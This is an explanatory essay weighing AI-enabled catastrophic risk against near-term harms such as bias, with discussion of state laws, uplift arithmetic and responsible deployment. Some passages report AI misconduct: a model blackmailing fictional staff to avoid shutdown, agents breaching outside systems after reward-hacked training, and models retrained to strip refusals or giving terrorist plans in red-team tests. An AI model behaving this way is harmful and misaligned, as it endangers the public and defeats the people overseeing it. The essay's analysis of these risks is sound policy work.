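# AI Combined with Other Technologies: Catastrophic Risk and the Case for Putting Near-Term Harms First

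## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects much of the physical world through other technologies. A model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, can guide someone through laboratory work or search a computer network for weaknesses, and an army can build one into a weapon or a command system. Some researchers, officials and heads of AI companies argue that such combinations could kill people on a mass scale or do comparable damage. Others answer that AI already does harm through bias, false information and careless deployment, and that attention, money and law should go to these harms first. Much of what they ask for is called responsible deployment, which means testing, documenting, monitoring and correcting an AI system in the setting where people use it, with someone answerable for the results.

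These two claims can both be true, because the first is about what could happen and the second is about what should come first. A person can accept that AI might help someone start a pandemic and still want the legislature to begin with software that wrongly refuses people loans, because that software already exists and lawmakers know roughly how to regulate it. Another person can regard the lending software as a serious wrong and still put the pandemic first, because it would kill so many people. Whether a possible catastrophe should come first also depends on how likely it is, how large the present harms are, what anyone can do about either, and whether work on one takes anything away from the other. Most of the disagreement is about those questions.

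### Three meanings of "priority"

People on both sides say that their concern is the priority, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

People who put one harm first sometimes mean that it is larger. The usual measure is expected harm, which is probability multiplied by size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event killing a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, more than a present harm that kills 500 people a year and less than one that kills 2,000. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll falls to ten. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. It also requires a common unit, and many near-term harms, such as an unfair rejection for a job, do not involve deaths.

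Sometimes they mean that the next unit of money or effort would do the most good if spent on a particular risk. This doesn't depend only on the size of the risk. Another million dollars might prevent more harm if a hospital spent it on repairing a faulty triage model than if a research group spent it on a far larger danger that nobody yet knows how to reduce. The reverse could be true if the larger danger had a cheap and neglected remedy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, cite the advice of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then spread effort in proportion to expected harm. Spreading effort this way is sound only if the risks respond to effort in much the same way, and whether they do is part of the dispute.

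And sometimes they mean that law should address one harm first. A legislature needs someone to hold responsible, a duty clear enough for a court to enforce, and enough evidence to persuade a majority. Harms that have already happened tend to meet those conditions more easily. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that most state AI laws and proposals in the United States concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. New York's law, which addresses catastrophic harm, is an exception. The argument for legislating before a harm occurs is that some damage cannot be undone, so a law passed afterward would come too late.

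A person could consistently hold that catastrophe is the larger harm, that the next dollar would do more good if spent on fighting fraud, and that lawmakers should work on both at once. Proving one of these claims would not settle the other two.

### The basic terms

*Near-term harm* is harm from AI systems already in use or about to be, such as discrimination, false information, fraud and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). For example, a recruiting model might mark down applicants from one ethnic group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

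*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of a single event or process causing mass death or comparable damage. For example, a group might follow a chatbot's advice to make and release a pathogen that kills hundreds of thousands of people. Authors differ on how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

"Near-term" describes when a harm arrives and "catastrophic" describes how large it is, so the two terms are not opposites. An AI-assisted attack next month that killed a great many people would be both. People who treat the terms as opposites assume that large harms are also distant.

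*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A totalitarian government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. Grey and Segerie call a catastrophe existential if people cannot rebuild afterwards and learn from the mistake. Existential risk is therefore a narrow part of catastrophic risk, and doubting that AI could cause extinction is not a reason to doubt that it could help cause a pandemic that kills a million people.

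*Dual use* describes knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that a model that can help with legitimate virology experiments can probably also help with experiments that create harmful pathogens. He concludes that a developer cannot maximize a model's usefulness and minimize its risk at the same time.

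An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can run and alter it without the developer's supervision. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Someone might download such a model, retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and upload the altered version for others. Casper estimates that such retraining costs hundreds of dollars or at most a few thousand, and says that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, turns up about 15,000 models altered in this way. The developer of a closed-weight model controls all access to it, and can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and cut off a user.

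*Uplift* is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a chatbot, and 20 of 100 complete it with the internet alone. The uplift is ten percentage points. *Marginal risk* is the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, already allow. A chatbot that repeats a poison recipe from a library book adds very little. A chatbot may also make people much better at one step of building a weapon yet add almost no risk, because nearly everyone still fails at a later step.

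California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses the idea of marginal risk. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces it as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public can already find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", a foundation model being a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer can therefore argue in its defence that the information was already in a textbook, but not that a competitor's chatbot already provided it. If developers could compare each new model with the last one, every release might look nearly harmless while the total risk kept growing.

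### Where "catastrophic" begins

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

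New York legislators used the same definition in a bill to amend the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and added that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026, as JURIST reported in *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the definitions in all three states as virtually identical.

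*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper by Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center, takes its threshold from laws of this type. It concerns terrorist incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Other authors use much higher thresholds. In some forecasting tournaments, panels of people estimate the probability that a tenth of humanity will die.

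| Source of the threshold | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident of a listed kind |
| Belfer Center paper | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage | A terrorist incident |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion lost | Intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation also qualifies |
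| Grey and Segerie | About a tenth of the world's population affected | None | Wide geographical spread, with recovery possible |
| Some forecasting tournaments | A tenth of humanity dead | None | None |

One threshold for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of the world's roughly 8 billion people, is 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the state laws' threshold of 50. The comparison is rough because the state laws count serious injuries along with deaths. Few events in history would meet the higher threshold. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 50 and 100 million people, or 3 to 6 per cent of everyone alive. A pandemic that killed the same share of people today would cause 240 to 480 million deaths, still less than a tenth of humanity.

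Two people can therefore appear to disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe when they are talking about different events. When Casper says there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", he means an attack with more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill 800 million people can still agree with him.

The state laws and the expert survey also weigh money against human harm differently. The laws set their thresholds at $1 billion or 50 casualties, which is $20 million per casualty. The survey sets its thresholds at $100 billion or a million deaths, which is $100,000 per death. The survey's death threshold is 20,000 times the laws' casualty threshold, but its money threshold is only 100 times theirs, so an economic loss can reach the survey's catastrophic level far more easily than a death toll can.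 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that respondents may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. This affects how to read their finding that experts gave most of the listed risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years. Fraud or false information could qualify without killing anyone, and so could slow processes such as rising inequality, which the state laws exclude because they require a single incident.

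### From the open letters of 2023 to late 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop. The signatories listed present and future dangers together, including propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation.

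On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence. Its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and more than 100 professors of AI. The statement does not rank extinction against bias or misinformation, and Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said at the time that societies can manage several risks at once. Many readers still took it as a ranking. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and members of Human Rights Watch objected that speculation about the future was distracting from known harms, and people began to speak of two camps, "AI safety" and "AI ethics".

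The subject of the warnings has shifted since then. The signatories of the May 2023 statement warned of extinction, while two years later California's legislators wrote a law about a single incident with 51 casualties, naming hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible causes. Even a good objection to the idea of extinction does not apply to a law of that kind.

By late 2026, AI systems could do things that made older claims on both sides out of date. Harvard Gazette reported that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia that year. Casper judged models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to be "superhumanly good" at finding vulnerabilities and keeping up an attack. He thought an open-weight model might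 match them by around Christmas 2026, since open models tend to trail closed ones by about six months. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026; republished by Homeland Security News Wire) reports interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, who said the group had used leading AI systems to make its bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. Juelich also cites a November 2026 finding by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from four well-known chatbots. Obtaining a plan is not the same as carrying out an attack, and interviews with former fighters cannot show how much AI helped the group. Even so, sceptics can no longer maintain, as some did in 2023, that the dangerous uses are all hypothetical. Those who expected disaster soon after GPT-4 also have something to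 explain, because developers passed that model long ago and Juelich writes that the cases she knows of have not reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

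## The argument that AI combined with other technologies could cause mass harm

No AI-assisted attack on a mass scale has yet come to light, so the case for expecting one rests on an argument about what capable AI would change. Its fullest recent statement is by Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026 as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Other authors defend parts of it. Set out in order, it runs:

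1. Some technologies can already kill people on a mass scale.
2. Few people have been able to use them, because doing so takes skill, labour and coordination.
3. Capable AI supplies skill, labour and coordination cheaply.
4. Safeguards will not cover every AI model.
5. Therefore more people and groups will be able to cause mass harm.

The four premises are empirical. Past attacks and failed attempts can show what has held people back. Trials can measure the uplift AI gives, and testers can find out how many released models will help a would-be attacker. The conclusion inferred from these premises concerns only what people will be able to do. Forecasting an attack also requires a claim about how many of those people would want to carry one out, and much of the disagreement with Amodei is over that claim.

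### Why so few people have used such weapons

The fear that destructive power will spread to individuals is older than modern AI. Amodei takes it from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote some 25 years ago that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, while newer technologies such as genetics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Disease can kill millions of people, as smallpox did in 1519 and 1520, when it killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Amodei worries about biology far more than about hacking, partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. He also thinks cyberattacks are easier to defend against than pathogens, which spread by themselves while governments have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for a whole population.

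Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that capability has limited mass-harm attacks more than motivation has, because carrying them out takes special knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. One member, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but he tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. The cult did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult's members never worked out where and how to release it. They could have killed hundreds or even thousands if they had carried out their original plan.

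Later terrorists had no more success with weapons of mass destruction. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that the Bush administration feared terrorists with such weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that terrorists went on to make only crude ones that killed few people. The article nonetheless says that AI and synthetic biology may now change this. The record is consistent with the premise that few terrorists had the necessary skills, but also with the possibility that most preferred guns and bombs, in which case making those skills easier to acquire would change less.

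### What capable AI would supply

Amodei's argument concerns what he calls powerful AI, which did not exist when he wrote but he thought might be only one or two years away. Such a system would surpass a Nobel laureate in most fields and work by itself for days or weeks, ordering materials and directing experiments through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed and have them work together. Anyone who rented some of these copies would have the equivalent of an expert adviser, a staff and an organisation.

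The adviser matters most in his account of biological weapons. He is more concerned about a model's ability to guide an ordinary person through a long process, and help whenever something goes wrong, than about the facts it can provide. He compares this to technical support for someone with a broken computer, but lasting weeks or months.

Armed groups already use AI in place of scarce expertise. According to Juelich's article in Homeland Security News Wire, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. A former Boko Haram commander told her, "Trial and error can kill you", and said that AI gave his group accuracy. Both groups already had weapons, fighters and commanders, so these cases are evidence that AI can make an existing armed group more effective. That is a smaller claim than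 that AI can turn an isolated person into a mass killer.

How much skill AI adds in biology is still disputed. Amodei reports that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements pointed to a possible doubling or tripling of the chance of success in some relevant areas, while a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no statistically significant gain in attack planning. The claim about coordination has less support. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how wars outside the great powers affect the danger of catastrophic terrorism, treats AI-enabled coordination as a realistic possibility but the most uncertain of the ways AI might help terrorists.

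### Why safeguards would leave gaps

Developers can try to stop their models from giving this help, and the argument holds only if those efforts would not be enough. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper says that developers of closed-weight models can monitor users, keep hazardous biology out of the training data, and spend more than a million hours of chip time finding and fixing ways to trick the model. If a developer does all of this well, he says, the model will be very secure, though not perfectly so. He therefore expects the first very large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

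*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which he wrote with colleagues, examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. The scenarios can show how a series of mistakes might lead to an attack, but not how likely that is. The predictions are more useful as evidence because anyone can check them after the first such attack.

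Companies have a financial reason to leave closed models poorly protected. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, and Amodei says they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. A company that dropped its classifiers would save that money, while the added danger would fall on everyone.

Open-weight models pose a technical difficulty because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, but that a determined attacker may, and may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot recall a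 model once people have downloaded it. Defenders of open release reply that it lets more researchers inspect the models and find their flaws. Because developers lack control after release, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that they judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get it to do after retraining. By that standard, a model that would be safe enough behind a company's filters may be too dangerous to publish.

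Recent tests suggest that the gaps in AI models' safeguards are wide. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models, and three in five of the models failed, as CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Every model stripped of its safeguards failed. The standard was strict, since one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail, and the testers did not examine whether a person could have acted on the answers. Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones overall, so keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe.

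There are also barriers outside the model. A company that makes DNA to order, for instance, can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. Amodei supports a law that would require such checks, but notes that no US federal rule did when he wrote.

### Ability and the wish to kill

Amodei's central point is that few people have had both the ability and the wish to kill on a large scale. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot release a plague. Someone who could release one is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, discipline and a promising career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers at great risk to themselves. People with more of the ability may even tend to have less of the motive. If AI gives a virologist's ability to anyone who asks, the loner no longer needs the discipline or years of training.

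He acknowledges exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters. He also acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against a negative correlation. He answers that we mostly see the attackers who succeed. If success takes great ability, those attackers will be able people, regardless of how able would-be attackers are in general. He predicts that if success becomes easier, less able people will start to succeed too, as they already do in crimes that take little skill.

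Transformer first replies that many people already have the training. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, but the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use a biological weapon.

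This is good evidence that ability alone does not produce attacks, but Amodei agrees. His claim is about people who lack the ability now. Biologists are a poor guide to them, because the training favours patient people with a lot to lose. Even a very low rate of attacks can also matter if enough people are able to attempt one. At 10,000 a year, American universities would have trained about 250,000 such biologists in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 250,000 people able to attempt a mass killing would do so. If AI gave that ability to ten million more people, the same rate would produce 40 attempts.

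That calculation treats every biologist as able to attempt a biological attack, but most of them probably could not make a pandemic weapon. If so, the rarity of attacks is weaker evidence of their restraint, and a chatbot that raised its users to the level of an ordinary biologist would still leave them unable to make such a weapon.

The objection Amodei himself rates highest is that people who could use AI this way may not bother. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. It also takes months of careful work, which may be more than most disturbed individuals can manage. Terrorism specialists give this objection some support. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, reliable and adaptable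 tools over sophisticated ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Amodei thinks this is weak protection. He says that motives change and that mass murderers copy one another. Serial killing was more common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooting later, and no new technology explains the shift. Ideological terrorists such as the September 2001 hijackers have also been patient. If AI made biological weapons cheap and easy, a preference for cheap and easy methods would no longer protect anyone, although whether AI would do this is disputed. Amodei still thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as one becomes widely possible. He expects the danger to accumulate across millions of people over a few years. One respondent in the survey by Saeri and colleagues similarly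 called such capabilities low in probability and high in impact.

### An illustration with five stages

Most attempts would fail, and an example with invented numbers shows what AI might do to the odds. Suppose an attack has five stages, such as choosing a method, getting materials, making the weapon, avoiding detection and releasing it. The attacker must succeed at all five, has a 25 per cent chance at each, and success at one has no bearing on the others. The overall chance is

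0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that AI raises three of the stages to 50 per cent:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.008,

or about 0.8 per cent. The chance has risen eightfold, because it has doubled three times. It would rise eightfold whatever the chances at the two stages that AI does not affect, but the size of the final risk depends heavily on them.

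| Chance at each of the two unaffected stages | Overall chance without AI | Overall chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1 in 640,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

Measuring a large improvement at a few stages of an attack therefore does not show how dangerous AI has made the attack as a whole. According to Transformer, most evaluations of biological risk test whether a model can guide someone in designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, says that researchers understand the operational side less well, which is where Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack fell short.

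The assumption that the stages are independent is also doubtful. A group with money, training and discipline will tend to do well at all of them. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and has a 70 per cent chance of success at each stage, while the other nine have a 20 per cent chance. The average chance per stage is still 25 per cent, but a group picked at random now succeeds about 1.7 per cent of the time, roughly 17 times as often as in the first calculation. The skilled groups account for nearly all the successes.

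If AI then doubles the unskilled groups' chances of success at each of three stages, their overall chance rises eightfold, from 0.03 to 0.26 per cent. The chance for a group picked at random rises only from 1.7 to 1.9 per cent. With these numbers, AI adds much to the danger only if it helps people who are already skilled or brings in a great many unskilled ones. About 525 unskilled groups without AI, or 66 with it, would produce as many successful attacks as one skilled group. The argument therefore depends heavily on Amodei's belief that there may be a large number of malicious but otherwise average people.

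AI could also link the stages of an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* anticipates that AI agents will do this and shorten the time an attack takes. An attacker who relied on one system throughout would benefit from its strengths at every stage but would also be exposed to its mistakes, and the developer could end the whole plan by closing the attacker's account.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. Someone with a 25 per cent chance of getting through a stage on each try has a 58 per cent chance over three tries, if the tries are independent. This is one reason to take Amodei's comparison with technical support seriously, since help in understanding a failure makes another try worthwhile. But each try costs money and gives the police another chance to notice.

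### Misuse, accident and agents acting outside their instructions

The argument about ability and motive applies only to people who intend harm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts possible AI crises by several features, including whether anyone intends the outcome and whether a human approves the decisive action or an AI system carries it out alone. These distinctions help separate deliberate misuse from two other routes to mass harm.

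Mass harm could also happen by accident. A laboratory might use AI to design a well-meant experiment on a virus, overlook a flaw in the design and let a more dangerous strain escape. Because the people involved would be acting in good faith, the restraint of trained biologists would offer little protection, and filters that look for malicious requests might not help either. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds what he calls structural risk, in which the rapid spread of AI through society creates dangers that no single failure or attacker explains. The five-step argument does not cover that kind of harm.

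AI agents might also do damage that nobody asked for. Amodei argues that training is unpredictable and sometimes produces strange, persistent behaviour, which would do more harm in a more capable system. He rejects both the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek control and the claim that a system trained to follow instructions could never do anything dangerous unprompted. In one of Anthropic's laboratory experiments, its model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees when told that they were going to shut it down. Critics call such tests artificial, but Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only afterwards.

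Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a more sceptical account of the agent incidents of 2026, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face. It argues that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then set its agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured test with standard safeguards switched off. It finds no clear evidence of this kind of dangerous behaviour in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and it considers misuse by people by far the more obvious risk. If this account is right, better training and more secure tests would prevent many such incidents, and we can explain them without supposing that the agents had purposes of their own. But breaking into other people's computers is harmful whatever caused it, and the article itself says that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

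## The argument for putting near-term harms and responsible deployment first

Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender also wrote about the agent incidents of 2026 and blamed the companies. In Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish translation of their essay, they argue that calling software a superintelligence, or saying that models are out of control, shifts responsibility from the people who built the product to the product itself and advertises it as superhuman.

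People who want to address near-term harms first rely on five arguments. They say that these harms are established, that they fall on people with little power to refuse them, and that researchers can measure them and so test remedies. They also say that talk of catastrophe flatters AI developers and may lead to laws that favour them, and that fixing today's systems builds the institutions any later danger would require. Someone could reject the argument about developers and still find the other four convincing.

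### Denying the danger and ranking it lower

Some of these authors deny that there is a catastrophic danger to rank against near-term harms. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeats a judgement from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that the evidence for the doom scenarios is thin or "even nonexistent". In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru says she has to keep telling journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, was slightly less dismissive in a 2024 interview, calling the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" (quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

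Others accept the danger but give it a lower priority. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that extinction through a superintelligent AI is possible but too unlikely to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they support some research on it. Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects when hypothetical superintelligence dominates the debate. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker asks for an assessment that gives present risks their due weight.

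Nearly all of this concerns extinction or superintelligence. Richards and colleagues explicitly accept that flawed or misused AI could kill millions of people, for instance if a government built it into a nuclear strike system. Their view of disasters short of extinction is therefore closer to Amodei's than their title suggests.

### Harms that exist and the people who bear them

Within days of the 2023 pause letter, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to it through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). The letter had cited their earlier paper on the dangers of large language models. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said it addressed none of the harms already under way. They named worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a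 few hands.

An advantage of their argument is that it doesn't require forecasting these harms. Richards and colleagues add that planning around distant scenarios is impractical because the unknowns multiply the further ahead one looks, while researchers have already documented present harms and proposed remedies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) turns this into a formal ranking. It classes lost jobs, bias and concentrated power as observable risks, and misaligned superintelligence and self-improving AI as speculative ones, with the entry "none observed".

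However, an established harm is not necessarily larger than a speculative one, and the boundary between the two is not always clear. El Louadi's evidence for lost jobs is itself a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are at risk. He also wrote in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack killed no one and did not involve superintelligence, but it made the worry that AI agents might work together against outside systems an observable harm rather than a speculative one. Waiting for a harm to become established is also a poor policy when its first occurrence might kill a million people.

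The second argument is that the people harmed by AI are often not the ones who choose to use it. A job applicant does not choose the software that scores her application, and may never learn that it exists. The employer chooses it, and if he is happy with the people he hires, he has little reason to ask about those he rejected. Competition between software vendors therefore won't correct software that wrongly rejects applicants. DAIR's statement says that such people, those most affected by AI, should have a say in decisions about it. Its examples include immigrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems.

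The people who lead the debate seldom face AI's near-term harms themselves. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a summary of a journal article by Jecker and colleagues, reports Jecker's view that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a bank loan or parole. Margaret Mitchell made a similar point in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

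This is a good reason to distrust an agenda that the industry sets alone, because people tend to overlook dangers that don't threaten them. It is a weaker reason to give catastrophic risks lower priority, because a pandemic would also strike people who had no say in the technology behind it, and those with poor housing or no doctor would be less protected than the heads of AI companies. A concern for fairness to the powerless therefore supports preventing both kinds of harm.

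### Measuring a harm and testing a remedy

When a harm can be measured, people can find out whether a remedy works. In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, the data scientist Jesse McCrosky describes asking a model to judge from photographs whether people were trustworthy. He found that racial bias often influenced its answers. A developer could change the model and show it the same photographs to see whether the bias had shrunk, but nobody can run an equivalent test on a proposal for preventing extinction.

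Responsible deployment turns this into a routine. For example, a hypothetical employer might receive 10,000 applications a year for warehouse jobs and want software to score them and pass the best to a recruiter.

Before the software decides about anyone, the employer runs it on past applications and compares the results by group. Suppose it passes 30 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women, so the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80 per cent is a sign of possible discrimination. To investigate the gap, the employer asks recruiters who cannot see the software's scores to mark which applicants are qualified. If the software rejected 10 per cent of the qualified men and 25 per cent of the qualified women, it is making more mistakes about women. It may be marking people down for career breaks, in which case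 the employer has the vendor remove that factor and then repeats the test.

Such a test has limits because recruiters may have biases of their own and small groups give unclear results. For example, if only 40 applicants disclose a disability, a 30 per cent pass rate would predict twelve passes, but chance alone would produce eight or fewer about one time in nine.

The vendor documents the software's limits by recording its training data, the jobs and languages tested, and the groups that were too small to check. An employer who reads that the tests covered only English-language applications for warehouse work knows not to use the software to choose nurses. DAIR's statement called for the law to require such documentation, including disclosure of the training data and the model's design.

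An employer can allow appeals by telling rejected applicants that software scored them and giving them access to a person who can reverse the decision. Appeals correct individual mistakes and can reveal a pattern. But they are a poor measure of the error rate, because many people with a good case will never appeal.

After release, the employer repeats the group comparison every month because applicants change and vendors update their models. It also has recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications, since data on the people it hired can't show whether the software turned away good candidates.

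Before launch, the employer decides what result would make it withdraw the software, names someone with the authority to switch it off, and keeps enough recruiters to do the work by hand. Google did something similar in February 2024. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it took Gemini's image generator offline for more testing after the system produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

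Each step depends on an organisation that controls the system and has a reason to cooperate. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to plan an attack will not test it for fairness or report its failures. The victims have no decision to appeal, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Monitoring also depends on learning from failures. That is acceptable for a hiring screen, because the employer can find and reconsider applicants who were wrongly rejected, but it is no use if the first failure is a pandemic.

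Rules that apply only once a model is released would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that the attack happened during OpenAI's internal security tests, and that OpenAI traced it mainly to a research model the public could not use. Responsible deployment could have covered it if that included testing and monitoring a company's own experiments.

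Measurable harms are not always easy to fix. El Louadi himself rates bias as only moderately tractable and the concentration of power as hardly tractable at all. Researchers can also measure some of what matters to catastrophic risk, such as how much a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory. They cannot measure how often attackers would use that help, so near-term work does have an advantage in that respect.

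### Whose interest the warnings serve

Regulatory capture is what happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Critics argue that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies do this. In their account, the warnings make a product look immensely powerful, which attracts investors and customers, and make its builders look like the only people who understand it. Politicians then turn to those builders for advice, and the resulting rules focus on future systems and leave current business alone. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) focuses on the builders' claim to special understanding, arguing that the industry's prophets present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can keep humanity safe from it.

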